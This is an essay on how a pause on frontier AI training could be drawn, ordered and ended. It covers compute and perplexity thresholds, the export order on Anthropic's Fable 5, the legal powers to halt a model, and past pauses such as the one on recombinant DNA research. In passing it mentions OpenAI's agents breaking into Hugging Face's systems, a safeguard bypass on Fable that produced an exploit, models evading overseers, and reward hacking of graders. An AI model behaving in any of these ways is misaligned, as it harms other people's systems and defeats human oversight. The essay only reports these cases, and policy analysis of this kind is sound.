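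The threshold that legislators choose determines who has to stop. At 10^26 operations, the level in the FRONTIER Act, the same 10,000 chips would need 289 days. The lower threshold of 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. It is roughly the scale of GPT-4, and the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25, but there it triggers extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, rather than a halt. A threshold that works for those duties may be too low for a moratorium, because even developers just above it would have to stop work.

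The wording of the law can close some gaps in the count. The law has to state whether fine-tuning counts towards the total, or a company could stop at 9 × 10^24 operations and call the rest a separate project. It also has to account for numerical precision, because many chips can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a plain count treats them alike. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and gain some of the large model's ability without repeating its training. A count of training operations also leaves out the computation a model uses when it is running, although many models do better on hard problems with more of it.

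Better algorithms cause a more serious problem. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed number allows more capable models every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from systems built between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the central rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would become cheaper as follows:

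| Months from now | Operations needed for the same performance | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 29 days |
| 8 | 5 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7 days |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10^24 | under 4 days |

After two years the developer could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold. If a model needs 10^27 operations today, a developer who stayed just below the threshold of 10^25 could match it after about four and a half years, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate. They might improve more slowly during the pause, because researchers test many of their ideas on large training runs.

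Progress has probably sped up since that estimate. The independent evaluator METR used figures OpenAI published in November 2026 to calculate that the company's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs may explain some of this, so the result can't be converted directly into a new halving time. But if the halving time were now four months instead of eight, the four and a half years would shrink to a little over two.

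The Sanders–Casar bill provides for a yearly adjustment because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. If it halves every eight months, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by a factor of 2.8 each year, to about 3.5 × 10^24 after the first, to keep forbidding the same level of ability. If it halves every four months, the factor would be eight. Each cut would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under a rule written for the largest companies, so the secretary would face growing pressure to keep the threshold where it is or raise it.

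A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would handle changes to its threshold of 10^26 operations differently. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This protects developers from an official who keeps changing the threshold, but it relies on Congress to act quickly. Because the abilities of models of a given size improve severalfold a year, a threshold that only Congress can change will usually be out of date.

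### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it refers directly to the abilities people fear. A model that can design a pathogen exceeds the threshold however little computation went into it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer may learn that it has broken the law only after doing so. Testing at intervals during training reduces this risk, but a model can still gain an ability between tests.

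Officials can also learn more from tests about what a model can do than about what it cannot. A model that designs a working exploit clearly has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or a little fine-tuning. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban seem to have recognized this. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in early September, defined superintelligence to include any system that people could easily modify to reach the forbidden level.

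That summary also set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished, referred to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Today's best models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the earlier definition could have made them illegal at once.

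Even the later version leaves the hard choices to officials. To decide whether a system surpasses people in most domains, they need a list of domains and a standard of comparison. A model might beat the average adult at nearly everything on the list but the best specialist at only a third of it. The other half of the definition, the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity, cannot be tested directly. Officials would have to infer it from narrower results, such as how well a system hacks into networks or evades its overseers, and experts could reasonably disagree about when those results are enough to establish it.

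The precursor characteristics are easier to observe, so they cover far more systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection has considerable merit. When they announced the bill, the sponsors argued that AI models had bypassed restrictions to hack into computers, had created new viruses and could automate research to build smarter AI. Almost any chatbot can also deceive humans, since it can write a convincing lie when a user requests one. If that capacity alone is enough, the ban covers ordinary products and Casar's assurance about ChatGPT is wrong. If the law requires a greater degree of deception, it has to specify how much.

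Accounts of the bill also differ on how it treats self-modification. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that can change their own functions, while Stan describes that ability as a warning sign for the department to watch. Treating such warning signs as reasons for inspection would be more workable than a ban, because officials could respond to a test result by looking harder or ordering the developer to remove the ability, without making a criminal of everyone whose model failed.

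Compute and capability thresholds work better together than either does alone. Training compute is cheap to measure and known early, so officials can use it to choose which models to examine. They can then decide what to do based on capability tests, which are slow and expensive but measure danger more directly. S. 2938 was built roughly this way, with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations identifying the systems for a federal testing programme. According to the copy of the bill at Congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, drawing on the test results. This approach would miss small models with dangerous abilities, because they would fall below the compute threshold and never be tested.

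### Restricting a use or a building

A rule about use is the easiest to understand, because people know what they use AI for. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further by forbidding a model that could help make such a weapon, even if only hospitals ever used it.

A ban on certain uses works only when somebody intends one of them. Nobody did in the Hugging Face attack, so a ban of this kind would not have stopped OpenAI from building or running the agents. Such bans suit dangers that come from people's intentions, but they do little about a system that acts against its developer's intentions, which is the danger behind most calls for a pause on training.

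The size of a facility is the easiest thing to measure from outside, because large buildings are hard to hide and power connections are rated in megawatts. Sanders has introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. However, a megawatt of computing may train a frontier model, run a hospital's records or stream films, so a limit on size restricts all three. A halt on construction also doesn't affect existing capacity.

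A data centre's size is also a poor guide to whether it is used for training. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 14 megawatts. A rule limited to sites above 50 megawatts would not cover it, even though the cluster could perform more than 10^25 operations every month. A lower limit would cover more of the ordinary data centres, and a company could still split a training run among several small sites if the connections between them were fast enough.

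### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as a measure, an idea of Pachocki's.

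Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each piece that might come next. If it gave the pieces that actually came the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a model gave the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity on the passage is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum score that no new model may go below until its developer has made the case for safety.

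A limit on perplexity has advantages as a regulatory line. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as more computation does, so the limit would not become less effective as algorithms improve, as a compute threshold does. It is a single number and needs no list of human domains. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, which would spare them some of the uncertainty of a capability test.

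Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at writing software or planning a long job without making it any better at predicting the next word.

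Kaplan's objections are hard to answer if perplexity is the only limit. A company that reached the floor could stop improving its model's predictions and put its whole budget into reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. The company could also raise the model's perplexity on purpose, for example by leaving the kind of text that examiners use out of the training data. Relying on reinforcement learning might also affect safety, since rewarding results encourages shortcuts, such as breaking into the program that grades the model.

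Some of the other problems are solvable. Models divide text into pieces of different lengths, so examiners would have to measure perplexity per character to compare companies' models. They would also need a common passage that no model had seen in training. OpenAI's published record used the company's own code, which outsiders cannot check in the same way. Nobody has yet shown which score corresponds to human ability, so it is unclear how far above people a model at a given limit would be. Perplexity could still be a useful early signal alongside compute and direct tests, because a company that gamed one measure would not automatically escape the others.

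### How the line-drawing objection stands now

Villasenor's objection about size and metric is weaker than it was in 2023, because his questions now have workable answers. A company can tell whether it is about to use 10^25 operations, and the remaining doubts about fine-tuning or precision are the kind that tax law routinely settles with definitions. The objection is much stronger against a capability limit backed by prison sentences, such as the ban on systems that can deceive humans, because a careful company could not tell whether its product was legal.

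A drafter can partly answer his question about loopholes by adding up separate runs and including distillation, though someone would then have to detect the distillation. It is harder to say who would do the measuring, because the records belong to the companies, and an official who has only their reports cannot check their arithmetic.

The question about related technologies remains the most difficult, and how much it matters depends on how long the halt lasts. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 40 percent in six months. Legislators could allow for that by setting the threshold with some margin. Over ten years, the same trend would reduce the computation by a factor of about 33,000, and a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would need roughly nine days on a single chip. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long,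 but legislators writing a law meant to hold for a decade have to allow for the possibility.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty, which one of them described in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. The version they published in 2025 caps training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill, and also restricts research that would make training more efficient. The research restriction closes the gap that Villasenor pointed out, but a company would have to interpret what it covers, whereas it can calculate whether a training run exceeds the cap. A training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, while a better algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics by someone working on another problem.

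## Who has the legal power to order a pause

No US agency has clear authority to halt AI training, but several bodies can stop something narrower, such as a release, a building project or foreign access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers to take two of the world's most capable models out of service.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it could stop | Main limit |
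|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Training, deployment or construction | Congress has passed none |
| Export licence requirement | US Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | Does not cover Americans at home |
| State order or law | Governors, agencies and legislatures | Activity within the state | Federal law can override it |
| Injunction | A court | What the defendant is doing | Somebody has to sue and show harm |
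| AI Act measure | European Commission | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Does not generally cover work before release |

Until Congress acts, an American official who wants to stop a model has to borrow a law written for something else.

### The June order, step by step

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court when the dispute began, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

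The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June without details of the security concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

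Anthropic obeyed, but objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in a statute.

The public evidence on the technical facts favours Anthropic. The company reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The Atlantic Council notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable's capability was not unusual. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable but gave no details that outsiders could check.

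In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company cannot know what would trigger or end such an order.

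### The law behind the letter

Export lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. In it, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter was broader, applying to every foreign national in the world.

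The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

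Both are real powers, but applying them to an ordinary Fable customer depends on several doubtful legal claims. The model has to count as controlled "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter named no such item. A rule about particular countries also has to justify a worldwide order, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

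The hardest step is to treat using a model as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, and companies relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

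The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the Commerce Department's best available reply, that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But an engineer can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and the regulations still exclude such programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

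Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. To justify cutting off all foreign use on that ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

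Even if the government's theory is right, export controls are a poor basis for a pause. The order left Anthropic free to serve Americans and permanent residents, so a company with a reliable nationality check could keep serving its American customers under a similar order. Export controls also do not stop Americans from training a model in the United States. They could bar a laboratory's foreign staff from accessing its model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit with the law. But that might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

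### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to promise the opposite. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

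Agencies were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models.

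That clause protects companies less than it appears to. It limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and the June letter relied on export law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c). Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the letter a stark contradiction of the order. That is a fair description of the policy, but the letter and the order are legally compatible.

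The next case, OpenAI's, involved no order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, and described this as the first such request by the US government before a model's release. OpenAI launched the model the next day to a small group of trusted partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), there were around 20, and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI wrote that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

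Perez traces the government's leverage over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024. A requested halt is harder to contest than an ordered one, because if the company agrees to the request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although none does so alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The critics come from more than one political camp. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes proved its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the executive order, that the order's voluntary programme would work as compulsory pre-approval.

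A licensing law would normally set out what applicants have to show, how long the regulator has to decide and where applicants can appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to make it public. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had warned earlier that a president could use such a system to give one party's national committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the other.

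Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the evidence that companies are acting out of fear is circumstantial. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, so it might have agreed to a delay anyway. But the arrangement is clearly secret, and that alone makes it unsuitable for a moratorium, which has to bind every developer on terms that all of them can read.

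Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Beier and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) argues that Congress should also hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of the AI rules. Otherwise, an administration that finds a careful new process inconvenient could avoid it by sending another letter under the existing export controls.

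### States, courts and the European Commission

States can act within their borders, as New York has with its order on data centres. But state AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and Perez finds that these laws do not give officials the power to halt a running system. A company could also avoid a state order on training by moving the work to another state.

A court can order a halt only if somebody brings a case. Federal judges generally require the person suing to show that an injury has happened or is imminent, and that money would not repair it. Hugging Face could have met the first requirement after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control would find that requirement much harder to meet. An injunction binds the defendant, so it might stop one laboratory but not its competitors.

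Courts have done more in 2026 to restrain the government than to restrain AI companies. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was unlawful. The administration had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a fair hearing first. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

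The case was not about the June letter, but it shows that an official who wants to halt one company's work should put the reasons on file first and let the company answer them unless there is a real emergency. The judge also found the Pentagon's decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. That part of the ruling would not carry over to export controls, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review. Companies can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made the statutory argument when it sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to decide.

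The European Commission has the clearest written power to order a pause. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can first hold talks with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules.

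The EU therefore has a formal version of the power the United States improvised in June, with a named authority, a published legal basis and a penalty. This is still much narrower than a power to pause AI, because the Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model withdrawn in Europe can stay on sale elsewhere.

### Stopping a system already in use

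Most of the powers described so far concern people's access to a model. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that the law has very little to offer when an AI agent is already acting on other people's computers. He surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate the halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again.

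The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez asks who may press it, when, what counts as a safe state, and who is responsible if nobody acts. He thinks talk of a kill switch hides these questions by making a legal problem look like an engineering one. In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, used the phrase in the title of their AI Kill Switch Act.

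Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded separately under rules he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. The 80 percent figure may be too high, because a list of harms tends to leave out cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did any damage.

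The difference between the kinds of harm is more useful to a legislator, because a new power to order a halt would help least with agents, the systems that most worry supporters of a pause. When Hugging Face was attacked, its own defences stopped the intrusion, but nobody there knew where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, even a regulator with full legal power would not have known whom to order to stop.

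Perez would require operators to maintain, before any emergency, the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone can halt it. He would also let authorities order a halt at the level of infrastructure, such as the cloud services that agents run on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. Because some stops will fail, he also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

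### Villasenor's legal objection, three years on

In his 2023 Brookings commentary, Villasenor called a moratorium on training "legally dubious". He argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose one, and that even Congress's power to regulate commerce has limits. He also saw a good, though untested, argument that a company has a First Amendment right to train a model on a dataset it lawfully gathered. He predicted that a moratorium from either an agency or Congress would immediately be challenged in court.

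He is still right about the agencies. The June order did not cover training, and its authority over access was far from clear. But he did not foresee how little that would matter in the short run. Anthropic shut down its two best models within hours, and a customer, rather than the company, went to court 11 days later. The bargaining ended before a judge could settle the law. Unclear authority may be enough to halt one company for a few weeks if it wants to stay on good terms with the government. It would be much less reliable for halting several companies for months or years with billions of dollars at stake, since at least one would probably sue.

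His doubt about Congress's power is less convincing. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because homegrown marijuana could affect the national market. Training a model to sell across the country falls far more clearly within Congress's power. A statute like the Sanders–Casar bill would face serious questions about vague definitions, but probably not about whether Congress may regulate the AI industry.

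The First Amendment argument remains untested. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Even if courts decide that weights are speech, a pause could survive. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A cap on training computation has a similar defence, since it applies regardless of what the model is trained to output.

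That defence is much weaker for rules about research. Publishing a more efficient training method is clearly speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication in advance. The research restriction in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would therefore face a much stronger constitutional objection in the United States than the treaty's cap on training would.

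## How long a pause lasts and how it ends

A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*, New York has just passed a law that bans making or selling toys with built-in AI companions for children aged 12 and under in the state. The ban starts on 22 February 2027 and expires automatically five years later. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence instead ties the end of a pause to scientific consensus and public support.

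Pauses that end on a set date and pauses that end when a condition is met differ most when nobody acts. A dated pause ends unless its supporters win an extension, so a company that wants to resume work only has to wait, and the pause may lapse before anyone has built the safeguards that justified it. A conditional pause continues until somebody declares the condition met, so opponents of the technology can win by stalling. It may go on indefinitely if the condition is out of reach or if nobody has the job of deciding whether developers have met it.

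In a 2023 Brookings commentary, John Villasenor described the "what next?" problem of a six-month moratorium. He predicted that, as its end approached, some people would want another six months or more, others a complete lifting, and others a new framework that prohibited different activities. Companies would not know whom to hire, what research to fund or which products to plan. Ending the moratorium when a condition is met would not remove the uncertainty, because companies would know what had to happen before they could restart but not when.

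Villasenor offered this as a prediction. Scientists and governments have paused other risky work before, and the record of those pauses is mixed.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

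On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would have joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The halt was voluntary and was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new DNA molecules from spreading.

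The same letter included a plan for ending the halt. It asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The NIH created the committee that October. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, such as sealed cabinets and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments.

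The halt therefore lasted seven months for most experiments, and official rules took 23 months. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it.

The organisers made the halt easier to end by asking only how to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory, leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. If they had required agreement on those subjects too, they might never have ended it. But this left other people's objections unresolved. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended it. A board of local residents studied the question, and in February 1977 the city let the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

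### Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2017

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research alters a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss them. The discussions took longer than that, and the halt's organizers did not lift it until 23 January 2013. Researchers with American funding still had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.

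The US government imposed a pause of its own on 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on this research.

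A federal advisory board studied the question for a year and a half before reporting in May 2016. It had help from the National Academies and a contractor's assessment of risks and benefits. In January 2017 the White House described the review process that funding agencies needed and said that adopting such a process would be enough to lift the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its version on 19 December 2017, and the NIH resumed funding the same day, 38 months after the pause began.

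The pause produced a safeguard that required officials to review the riskiest proposals before funding them, and the new rule covered any potential pandemic pathogen instead of three named viruses. But the agencies had no deadline, and for more than two years no one had written down exactly what would count as finishing. The halt also narrowed over time. According to Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, it stopped 21 projects at first, and the agency later made exceptions for ten. The policy that ended the pause did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a replacement policy.

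### Police cameras in California and ChatGPT in Italy

California's Assembly Bill 1215, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 8 October 2019, barred police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. It took effect on 1 January 2020 and expired automatically on 1 January 2023. Supporters cited an American Civil Liberties Union test in which a commercial system wrongly matched photographs of 26 state legislators to arrest photographs.

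The law did not require anyone to study the technology, set an accuracy standard or draft rules for its use during those three years. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022, so the pause ended on schedule with nothing to replace it. Police departments could then use the technology again unless a local rule forbade it. Legislators tried and failed to restore the pause the following year. Facial recognition had improved a good deal since 2019, but the legislature had no finding on whether it had improved enough.

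By contrast, Italy's data protection authority gave one company a list of things to fix. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. On 11 April the authority published its demands, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to post a clear notice, name a proper legal basis, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected.

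The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. The pause could be short because the authority had separated what OpenAI needed to do before restarting from everything else it wanted to know. The authority allowed more time for a full age-verification system and continued its investigation, which led to a €15 million fine in December 2024 that OpenAI contested.

A regulator can make the end of a pause depend on specific changes when it knows what is wrong and the company knows how to fix it. A pause on training frontier models could not end this way, because nobody knows what changes would make a system safe if it were more capable than its developers. It would have to end much like the halt on gain-of-function research, which the government ended by creating a body to judge each case.

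### How well the "what next?" objection holds up

| Pause | Planned end | Actual length | What existed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | When researchers understood or could contain the hazards | 7 months for most experiments, 23 until federal guidelines | Containment rules and a federal committee |
| H5N1 experiments | 60 days | 12 months | Rules in some countries, with American ones to follow |
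| Gain-of-function funding | A new federal policy | 38 months | Review of risky proposals before funding |
| Facial recognition on police cameras | 3 years | 36 months | Nothing under the law itself |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A list of fixes | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, a right to object, an age question |

Villasenor's prediction came true for the H5N1 researchers, who had to continue their pause without an agreed way to end it, and in California, where legislators disagreed until time ran out. It did not come true for recombinant DNA or ChatGPT. In both cases, someone had the job of preparing the next step from the start or very soon after, and that step was modest enough to finish. The problem is real, but it comes from how people design a pause, so it is not a reason to reject every pause.

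The lengths of past pauses give less support to the 2023 letter. Only Italy's pause ended within the six months the letter proposed, and it covered one product. American officials took about two years to write their first rules on recombinant DNA and more than three for gain-of-function research, though far fewer people were affected and far less money was at stake than with AI. Six months would probably have been long enough for the laboratories to agree on interim safety protocols, as the scientists did at Asilomar, but not for a government to set up a regulator.

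The biology cases are limited evidence. Berg's colleagues competed for discoveries, but they did not have investors waiting for a return on hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies with such investors would have more reason and more money to fight over an extension.

### New York's three ways of ending one pause

Officials and legislators enacted more pauses on data centres in 2026 than on any other part of AI. Most of these pauses responded to worries about electricity and water, but their exit clauses raise the same problems that a pause on training would.

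On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause. It stopped discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline and that the one year people usually cite is Hochul's own estimate. The pause runs until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry, covering energy, water, air quality and noise.

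DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits or applications that the state had already found complete. It also exempts centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. In May, data centres requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, so many projects may try to restart together when the pause ends.

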